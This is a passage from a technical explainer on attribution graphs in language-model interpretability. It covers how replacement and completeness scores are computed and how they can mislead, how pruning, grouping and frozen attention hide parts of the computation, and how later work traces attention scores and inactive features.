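The sum ends, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can go on forever. There is also a shortcut. Multiplying the sum by $A$ gives the same series without its first term, so $AB = B - A$. Rearranging gives $(I - A)B = A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and hence

$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For the logit in the example, the paths add up as follows:

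| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – | 0.50 |
| Input token | – | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Error nodes | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The totals for the input token and the error nodes always add up to 1, because every path back from the logit ends at a token embedding or an error node, the only nodes without inputs. If a graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence values across those tokens, weighted by each token's probability.

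### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}$$

In the example, the score is 0.52, which means 52% of the influence on the logit comes through paths that a reader can trace back to the prompt. The other 48% comes through paths that trace back only to an error node.

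The completeness score is less strict. For each node $v$ with inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes. The completeness score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

Zhuo and colleagues take this average over the features and the logit, and give the logit itself a weight of 1. In the example the shares are 0.8 for the logit, 0.7 for F2 and 0.8 for F1, so the score is

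$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6 + 0.5} = \frac{1.62}{2.1} \approx 0.77$$

A program that averaged over all nodes would get a higher score. Token embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so none of their input comes from error nodes, and a simple implementation would give them a share of 1. Including them, with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, changes the score to $2.62 / 3.1 \approx 0.85$. The graph is the same, but the error nodes now count as fully explained. Completeness scores from two programs are comparable only if both average over the same kinds of node.

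The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain where every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.80 at any length, but the replacement score falls from $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two steps to $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ for seven.

There is an exact relation between the scores if one uses the definition of Zhuo and colleagues. The total influence of the error nodes is $\sum_v B_{t,v}(1 - f_v)$, which is also the unexplained part of the completeness average before division by the weights. Therefore

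$$1 - \text{Completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The sum of the weights is the average number of steps in a path from the logit back to its source. In the example, this sum is 2.1. Dividing 0.48 by 2.1 gives about 0.23, which is 1 minus 0.77. So completeness describes the unexplained share per step, and replacement describes what remains after all the steps.

### Published scores

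Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two 18L graphs on the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". The CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph made with per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The two graphs have similar completeness scores, but the CLT's graph has a higher replacement score. If Ameisen and colleagues averaged over the same nodes as Zhuo and colleagues, the relation above explains this gap. The average path has about 2 steps in the CLT's graph and 2.9 in the other, so a similar error at each step adds up to more in the other graph. The CLT's higher replacement score on this prompt would then come mostly from its shorter paths. Neither score shows whether the model itself uses those shorter paths.

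The 2026 scores come from Zhuo and colleagues, who wanted to reduce the error by distributing active features better across layers. A common way to keep a transcoder sparse is TopK, which keeps the $k$ features with the highest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks features from all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token. It ranks each feature by its activation times the size of its decoder vectors, which reflects how much the feature would write. Layers that are hard to reconstruct can then have more active features. Layer 16 had an average of 14.4 active features, and the last layer had 0.9.

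They compared it with three other CLTs for the same Qwen model, each with 32,768 features per layer, and averaged the graph scores over 100 prompts. Per-Layer TopK is a cross-layer transcoder despite its name, and has exactly ten active features in every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one limit on active features among all tokens in a training batch. The third CLT uses JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic used.

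| Graphs | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, CLT (one prompt) | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18L, per-layer transcoders (one prompt) | – | – | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Qwen, Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen, Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
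| Qwen, JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Cross-Layer TopK had the best replacement and completeness scores, but about 38% of the influence on the output still came from error nodes. It beat Per-Layer TopK by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. These gains are useful but much smaller than the amount that remains unexplained.

The table also gives reasons not to compare scores between models. The 18L graph and the best Qwen graphs have almost the same replacement score, although Qwen's reconstruction error is more than twice as large. Their completeness scores differ by 0.10, and by the relation above, most of this difference would reflect longer paths, which average about 3.9 steps in the Qwen graphs. The prompts and the exclusions also differ. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text, both when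 training the CLTs and measuring reconstruction.

Ameisen and colleagues give the reconstruction error for Haiku but neither graph score, so readers of the best-known graphs lack the scores that measure how much of each output starts at error nodes. Anyone can apply the formulas to the published graph files, but the results would be only rough because the files contain pruned graphs and the missing edges affect every total.

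### How a graph can score well and still mislead

The scores ignore the signs of the edges, so opposing effects do not cancel. In the two-layer model from the start, the absurd transcoder wrote −10 in layer 1 where the real MLP wrote 3, and an error term of 13 made up the difference. The logit then receives 2 from the embedding, −10 from the feature, and 13 and 4 from the two error nodes. Their absolute values sum to 29. The embedding accounts for 2 of that directly and 10 through the feature, so the replacement score is $12/29 \approx 0.41$.

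The poor transcoder for the same model, whose layer-1 feature wrote 1 instead of 3, gets a replacement score of 0.40. The absurd transcoder also scores higher on completeness, with 0.56 against 0.52. Its feature pushes strongly in the wrong direction, but the formulas count all of that effect as explained. Training would normally prevent a mistake this extreme, but smaller mistakes of the same kind could be spread over hundreds of features, and the scores would count them as explained too.

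Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. The absurd transcoder's replacement score would then fall to $2/19 \approx 0.11$, as it should. But suppose the layer-1 feature wrote +10 instead, with an error term of −7 to correct it. Setting the −7 to zero would remove the evidence of the mistake, and the replacement score would rise to $12/16 = 0.75$.

Ignoring signs can also make a graph look worse than it is. Two error nodes that add 4 and −4 to a logit cancel out, but they count as 8 units of unexplained input.

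The completeness score is an average, so a gap at the decisive step may hardly change it. Suppose a graph's weights add up to 4, close to the value for the Qwen graphs, and one of its features has an influence of 0.1. If all of that feature's input comes from error nodes, the completeness score is only 0.025 lower than if the feature were fully explained. The graph could still score above 0.90, even if that feature is the only link between the key word in the prompt and the answer. For a claim about one path, the shares $f_v$ of the features on that path are better evidence than either score for the whole graph.

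Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features, so an effect that runs through a mislabeled or unlabeled feature still counts as explained. If researchers used every neuron in the model as a feature, there would be no reconstruction error and both scores would be 1, but the graph would be about as hard to read as the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe their interpretations as typically much too coarse, and they regard the gap between those interpretations and what the features really represent as another major source of error.

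For this reason, a score means little without the number of active features. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction error of the four Qwen transcoders but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, which provide more paths for influence to flow through features.

### When better outputs do not bring better scores

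In their review, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders for GPT-2 to test whether a replacement model whose outputs are closer to the original's also has a higher replacement score. They trained the transcoders further on a combination of the usual reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original model and those of the replacement model without error terms (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical). They hoped this training would preserve more of the computation that matters and make error nodes less important.

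| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original's predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

Fine-tuning brought the predictions much closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell slightly. Lindsey and colleagues did not pursue the idea further, though they think a heavier weight on reconstruction or another form of end-to-end training might work better. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning lets later features compensate for errors in earlier ones. That would help a model that runs without error terms, but not a graph, where the error terms correct those errors before they reach the later features.

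A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better score either. The same review tested skip connections, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output. For per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, they reduced reconstruction error at the same sparsity but did not raise replacement scores. The authors believe that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. When these errors help reconstruct an MLP's output, reconstruction error falls, but their effect in the graph still starts at an error node. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections gave some overall advantage. Within one type of transcoder, reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated, so reconstruction error is a fair guide to replacement score if the architecture stays the same.

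### Error shares in an image model

*DifFRACT* reports the unexplained part in a different way, for graphs of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. This model processes the prompt and the picture in two parallel streams, and each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature instead of an output token. The shares keep their signs and refer only to the edges that lead directly into the target feature. They are averages over 86 graphs, after pruning:

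| Share of the target's input | Text features (35 graphs) | Image features (51 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Input embeddings | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Removed by thresholds or pruning | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The paper concludes that a graph for an image feature accounts for only about half of the quantity it is supposed to explain. The transcoders' reconstruction errors account for only part of the 30%. To save time, the program computes the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes per graph and merges the effects of the features it did not reach into additional error nodes. The published shares include both kinds of error.

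Keeping the signs avoids the absurd transcoder's inflated score, but it lets errors cancel. If two error nodes contribute 20% and −17%, their combined share is 3%, even though each has a substantial effect. So the 3.5% for text features is a net figure, and the individual errors may be larger.

The researchers also checked the graphs against the original model. For each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each in turn while the model ran, and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the sizes of these changes and the graph's influence values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all 870 pairs of features in the same order as the measured changes, and 0 would mean no relation.

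The average was 0.68 for image features and 0.55 for text features, so the graphs with far smaller error shares were worse at predicting the order of the effects. Among pairs of text features with similar predicted influence, the measured effects often differed by a factor of ten or more. The two groups had nearly equal linear correlations, 0.77 for image and 0.74 for text, but this measure depends mainly on the strongest effects. The 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies rather than a random sample, but they are still a good reason not to treat a small error share as a sign that a graph predicts the model's behaviour well.

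### Whether the errors are noise or computation

The opacity of error nodes matters more because they contain more than noise. An error vector is the true output minus the reconstruction, so it can contain both computation that the transcoder missed and corrections for what the transcoder got wrong. In the absurd transcoder, the error term of 13 consists of the MLP's actual output of 3 and another 10 that cancel the feature's mistake. Those 10 units are not part of the original model's computation, so not everything in an error node is hidden reasoning.

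There is good evidence that some of the error is real structure. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance fell by about 11% with each doubling of the number of features per layer, from 8,192 to 32,768. This suggests that part of the error consists of regular patterns for which the smaller transcoders had no features. Ameisen and colleagues likewise say that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know.

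If the trend continued, though, halving the error would take a transcoder with about 76 times as many features. Ameisen and colleagues also saw features become more specific as their transcoders grew, so a larger transcoder may reduce the error but produce features too narrow for the explanation a reader wants.

The skip connections are further evidence, because a linear map could not have improved the reconstruction if the missing part had been unrelated to the MLP's input. Some of what a sparse transcoder misses must therefore be a simple, systematic function of that input. That function may be of little interest, since it might only rescale information already in the residual stream, and the GPT-2 graphs did not score better when the transcoders included skip connections.

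The scrambled malware request is harder to dismiss. Haiku's refusal presumably depended on the prompt's content, so information from the scrambled words must have reached the refusal features. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so unless the raw token embeddings supplied that information on their own through attention, the error nodes contained information that Haiku used when it refused.

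## What else is left out: pruning, grouping, frozen attention and inactive features

A reader can see from the error nodes where a graph's explanation stops, but the graph doesn't mark where pruning deleted nodes. The simplified diagrams also omit most of the nodes that survive pruning. Even an unpruned graph has no nodes for whatever determined the attention patterns or for features that stayed inactive.

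### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues give pseudocode for a two-step pruning program. It first keeps the most influential nodes until their combined influence reaches 80% of the total, and deletes the rest along with every edge into or out of them.

The program then thins out the edges between the surviving nodes. It recalculates each node's shares of input from what is left, and scores every edge by multiplying the share it supplies by the influence of its target:

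$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = A_{t,s} \times \text{influence}_t$$

Nothing comes after an output token, so it has no influence of its own, and the program uses its probability instead. The program keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

Pruning can therefore remove an edge that supplies much of its target's input. Suppose one edge supplies half the input to a feature with an influence of 0.02, which gives the edge a score of 0.01. Another edge supplies only 5% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.03. The program would delete the first edge before the second, even if the written account depends on the less influential feature.

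*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a simpler rule, deleting every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed cut-off. Because the rule doesn't take into account what the target does, it would keep a large edge into a feature that affects nothing. Two pruned graphs of the same computation can therefore differ only because they were pruned by different rules.

### Arbitrary thresholds

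Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read. The scores given earlier for the International Advanced Security Group graph show how much depends on this choice. The last column is calculated from them:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per ten added nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
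| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

Adding nodes brings diminishing returns, but there is no reason in these numbers to choose 80% in particular. Going to 90% would cut the unexplained share from 0.30 to 0.17 but require two and a half times as many nodes. Whether that is worth it depends on how much time the reader has.

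The percentages are also hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only "very roughly" to a share of the total influence on the output. One reason is that influence values overlap, because a path through two features counts towards both. In the earlier example with two features, the shares of the logit's input add up to 1, but the influence values of all the nodes add up to 2.1. Keeping 80% of the summed values is therefore different from keeping 80% of the computation.

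To see what the default can hide, suppose one feature has 80% of the summed influence and forty others have 0.5% each. The program keeps the one feature and deletes all forty. The graph then shows a single cause, although the other features had a fifth of the influence between them. (Taken literally, the pseudocode would also delete a feature with 81%, because it keeps only nodes whose running total is at or below the threshold. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, this makes a difference of one node.)

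The forty deleted features may be related, because transcoders often spread one concept over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. If the forty deleted features were all variants of one concept, the reader would miss a concept with 20% of the influence, which is a more serious loss than forty unrelated features.

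### Why a pruned graph can look more complete than it is

Pruning can also make a graph appear to explain a larger share of a feature's input. Suppose a feature gets 50 units of input from features that survive pruning, 20 from an error node and 30 from features that pruning removes. A reader with only the pruned file sees 70 units, 50 of them from features, and concludes that the graph explains 71% of the input. If the removed input is counted as unexplained, the share is 50%.

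Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so their table doesn't have this problem, but scores that a reader calculates from a downloaded file do. If the file lists activations, the reader can partly check for missing inputs. An active feature's activation equals the sum of all its inputs (apart from any bias term), so if the activation is 100 and the edges add up to 70, 30 units are missing. The check gives only the net amount, so it would miss deleted inputs of +40 and −40, which cancel out.

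The same cancellation can affect published scores. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each deleted node to the error node at the same layer and position, and only then take absolute values. If the deleted features in the example instead contributed −30 units and shared a layer and position with the error node, the combined error would be $20 - 30 = -10$, and the graph would seem to explain $50/60$, or 83%, of the input. Counting the deleted features and the error separately would still give 50%. Scores for pruned graphs are comparable only if the researchers treated the deleted nodes the same way.

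For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues may compute only part of the graph. They can start at the output, compute the inputs to the most influential nodes found so far, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. This saves time, but readers cannot recover the uncomputed edges by changing the display settings.

Moderate pruning is still a better way to get a small graph than forcing the transcoder to be very sparse, provided that readers know how much it removed. Lindsey and colleagues compared GPT-2 graphs with the same final sparsity, some made with a sparser transcoder and others with heavier pruning. A mixture of the two gave the highest replacement scores. They recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning to reach the target size.

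### How features become boxes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group features into supernodes, which Ameisen and colleagues do by hand. They group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar output tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate this by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

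The arrow between two boxes is a weighted average over the members of the target box:

$$A_{T,S} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'_{t,s}$ measures the input that member $t$ gets from member $s$ of the source box. Ameisen and colleagues call $f_t$ "frac_external", apparently because it is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own box. Suppose a box has two features. One gets 90% of its input from outside the box, including 50% from the source box. The other gets 10% from outside, all of it from the source box. The arrow then has a strength of

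$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.46$$

A plain average would be 0.30. The weighting is sensible, because features that get most of their input from other members of the box provide little information about what activated the box as a whole. But the single arrow no longer shows that the two members had very different inputs.

Grouping can also hide stages of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that for ordinary-language prompts, unlike for two-digit addition, they merge features that do different jobs at different depths into single boxes such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request". A diagram with such a box would show one step where the model takes several.

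### Testing the reason for leaving things out

Ameisen and colleagues choose not to measure how much of a graph their diagrams cover, because they deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but routine. This is reasonable for some questions. Features for "this is a math problem" are presumably active for both 36+59 and 21+34, so they help explain why the model outputs a number, but not why it outputs 95. If a diagram is meant to explain the 95, low coverage from leaving out such features is not a defect.

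But low coverage can have other causes. A diagram may omit a second route to the answer, such as the shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", or more features for concepts it already includes. Much of the influence may also start at error nodes. Without a measurement, readers can't tell how much is missing, and they couldn't tell from a total alone which of the missing parts were routine.

A comparison by Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, allows a partial test. Neuronpedia features a hand-made diagram of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, with 21 features in five supernodes. Its completeness score is 0.70 and its replacement score only 0.30. Birardi and Paulo's program grouped 458 features for the same prompt and reached 0.83 and 0.53. (Both scores count only the grouped features as explained.)

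The program's eight groups are "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin" and features that promote the words "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". All of these are part of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, so the higher replacement score suggests that the hand-made diagram lacked more than routine background. However, features for "capital" and "state" could count as routine in questions about state capitals, in which case some of the difference fits the original reason. Even the larger grouping leaves 0.47 of the influence outside its eight groups.

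Ameisen and colleagues suggest a way to make the distinction less subjective, though they leave it to future work. Researchers could run a family of related prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them. A diagram's coverage of the remaining features would then be a fairer measure of whether it explains what is specific to one prompt.

### Automatic grouping with probe prompts

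Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, replaces hand-grouping with fixed rules. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes a few short prompts about them, typically four or five. The program records where each feature in the graph is active on these probes and assigns it one of four roles:

- A dictionary feature is most active on the same meaningful word each time, such as "Texas".
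- A concept feature is most active on a small family of related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt, without a clear peak.
- A "say" feature is in the later half of the model and peaks on small words like "is" or "the", just before the word it promotes.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Using several prompts helps in labeling features. For example, one feature in layer 20 peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so a reader might take it for a detector of that word. On the probe prompts it peaks on "is", "as" and "the", each time shortly before "capital", and the program labels it "Say (capital)". Every assignment follows from stated thresholds, so another researcher can check it and change it.

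To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the features for one city, state and capital, for instance, and strengthened those for another set. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the beginning of the new answer. They compared their groups with random features from the same layers and with the most influential features regardless of label:

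| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly carry information that influence alone does not. The success rates are generous, though, because for each pair the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. They tested random features the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the percentages are not estimates of how often a single planned swap would work. The default strength was 20, so a successful swap doesn't show that these features determine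 the answer at their normal strength.

The hand-made Dallas diagram steered the answer nearly as well as the automatic groups. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and used either the hand-labelled or the automatic Dallas groups as the target. The hand-labelled groups produced "Austin" for 38 states and the automatic groups for 40. A diagram with a replacement score of 0.30 can therefore contain features that steer the answer well while omitting most of the influence behind it.

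The method saves labour, but it has been tried on simple factual questions. Its rules depend on words that a program can find in the probes, and a plan, a tone or a reason for refusing may have no such word. It can also group only the features it is given, so it leaves out whatever the graph leaves out.

### Why information moved

The replacement and completeness scores can reflect deleted features if whoever calculates them counts the deletions as errors, but they cannot reflect what the method leaves out by freezing attention.

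Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position that receives information, and a key vector at every position it can draw on. The dot product of the query and each key is the attention score for that key's position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Because the method freezes these weights, a graph doesn't show the queries and keys that produced them.

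Ameisen and colleagues show the result with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The model repeated the name because it was already in the text, and the graph shows this as strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output itself.

A useful explanation would show why the model picked that word over the others. Researchers already knew a likely answer from small models, where "induction heads" find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The graph doesn't show this mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their method as a step backwards here, because earlier methods could explain the choice.

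Both scores could be perfect without the reader learning why the model attended to "Sally". If the output got all its input from features on "Sally", and those features got all theirs from the word itself, no influence would start at an error node and the replacement score would be 1.

The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question, where the mechanism is harder to guess. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option, but leaves out the step at which the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further outside the graph and found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these mattered.

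Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central. They say they also found many prompts for which leaving attention unexplained made their graphs "essentially useless". The well-known graphs are therefore poor evidence of how often frozen attention is a serious problem.

### Tracing the attention scores

Four months later, Anthropic published a method for filling the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, a head's score is

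$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix fixed by training. The researchers write each stream as a sum of feature vectors $v$ times their activations $a$, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the matrix product between their vectors is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs, so the program lists the largest contributions first.

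A reader also has to know which heads are responsible for an edge. This is hard with transcoders, because information can travel through chains of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so they can calculate how much of it each head carried.

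For "Aunt Sally", they found that the relevant heads combine two preferences, for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. They reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these features entered the attention scores of the selected heads. With a strong enough reduction, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change about 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the change.

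The explanation of the World War II case was less complete. The heads that carried the "B" information responded to "correct answer" features on the chosen option, and experiments that moved those features between options supported this account of why Haiku selected the option marked as correct. But error nodes obscured the inputs from the question to the "correct answer" features, so the new method only partly explained how Haiku determined which option was correct.

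The strongest case for tracing attention comes from a question about the colour of bananas. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. In both cases, the decisive features got strong inputs from fairly similar features on the word "banana". The important difference was in which attention heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did when it did not.

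Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph would have shown the banana features but not the comparison, and a sensible guess about the missing step would probably have been wrong.

### How far the attention remedy goes

Kamath and colleagues present a handful of case studies, with interventions for most of them, but report no average score over randomly chosen prompts. Because their method uses autoencoders instead of transcoders, effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may hold only for the exact prompt. They had tried methods that kept transcoders or replaced the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

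A large attention score also only partly explains why a head attended to a word, because the attention weight depends on the scores of the other positions too. If "Sally" has a score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 7, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of just 12%. A researcher may therefore need to know what lowered the other scores. The data include these negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues still have to find the important ones by hand. They also left the effect of word order in the "Aunt Sally" example for later work.

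A head's name may not describe what it does on other prompts either. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* introduces HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's behaviour on many texts. Anthropic says it built the tool because heads can look quite different on broad data than on a specific dataset. Kamath and colleagues likewise expect the heads they studied to have other functions on other prompts.

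Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They search large language models for small sets of directions in which queries and keys align, and report finding some that people can interpret.

### Replacing the attention layers

The OpenMOSS team takes an approach closer to transcoders. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a substitute for each attention layer, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It has many small units, only a few of them active at a time, and is designed to separate functions that a model may spread over several heads. They report that Lorsa finds cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction.

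This is evidence that the units are useful, but not that complete graphs made from them are correct. The 2025 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention* tested full replacement in a model with only two layers, using Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. The resulting graph recovered an induction circuit, but the researchers found no behaviour more interesting than this and no graphs involving transcoder features. They attributed both to the limits of such a small model.

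Since April 2026 anyone can make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows one for the Dallas prompt. Attention units appear as triangles, and clicking on one lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attended. Outsiders can therefore inspect a step that earlier graphs left unexplained. However, the announcement reports no intervention results and no scores for the graphs. Lorsa is also an approximation, so it can introduce reconstruction errors of its own.

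Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attention-based effects between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. In one comparison, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Such a model is much easier to explain, but its graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original. They would help an outsider understand a commercial model only if the developer had trained that model the same way.

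### Features that stayed inactive

An attribution graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, but sometimes the important fact is that a feature was inactive. Studying hallucinations in Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features off.

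Suppose, for example, that a "can't answer" feature gets 6 units of input by default and −8 from a feature for a familiar name. The total is −2, which is below the feature's threshold, so its activation is zero. The graph therefore has no node for the "can't answer" feature and omits the −8 edge, even if the familiar-name feature appears because of its other effects.

Omitting inactive features doesn't lower a graph's scores either, because the scores measure how well the graph accounts for the inputs of the nodes it contains, and inactive features aren't among those nodes. A graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still omit the reason the model produced an answer instead of "I don't know".

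Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but finding it among tens of millions is difficult. To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works well when there is an obvious comparison, but it gives up some of the method's main attraction, which is that researchers can explore a graph without deciding in advance what to look for.

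A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Told to answer as a preschool student, Haiku responds that it doesn't know the square root of 27. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributes to this response. When the question is about the square root of 25, the feature is inactive and Haiku answers. Strengthening the feature on that prompt makes a refusal more likely. Someone with only the graph for 25 would see no node for this feature and have little reason to consider it.

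Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. To find connections that hold in general, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ by a measure of how strongly they are active together:

$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

This removes large weights between features that are never active together. But if feature $i$ always keeps feature $j$ inactive, at least one of the two activations is always zero, so $\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j] = 0$ and the formula gives the most reliable suppression a strength of zero.

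In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues list how to find important suppressive edges as an open question. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed switching off active features in turn and looking for inactive ones that turn on. This method would not require a comparison prompt. It would find the "can't answer" feature in the example, because removing the −8 leaves an input of 6. It would miss the feature if two familiar-name features each contributed −8, because removing either one would leave a total of −2 and the feature would stay off.

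## Intervention experiments: do graphs predict what the model does?

Switching features off can reveal missing nodes, and it is also the main way to test whether a graph is right about the nodes it contains. Because a graph describes the local replacement model, "the Texas features raise 'Austin'" is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone changes those features in that model and measures the effect on "Austin". The 2025 review on Neuronpedia likewise describes the graphs as offering "circuit hypotheses" that interventions can test and refine.

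### Constrained and iterative patching

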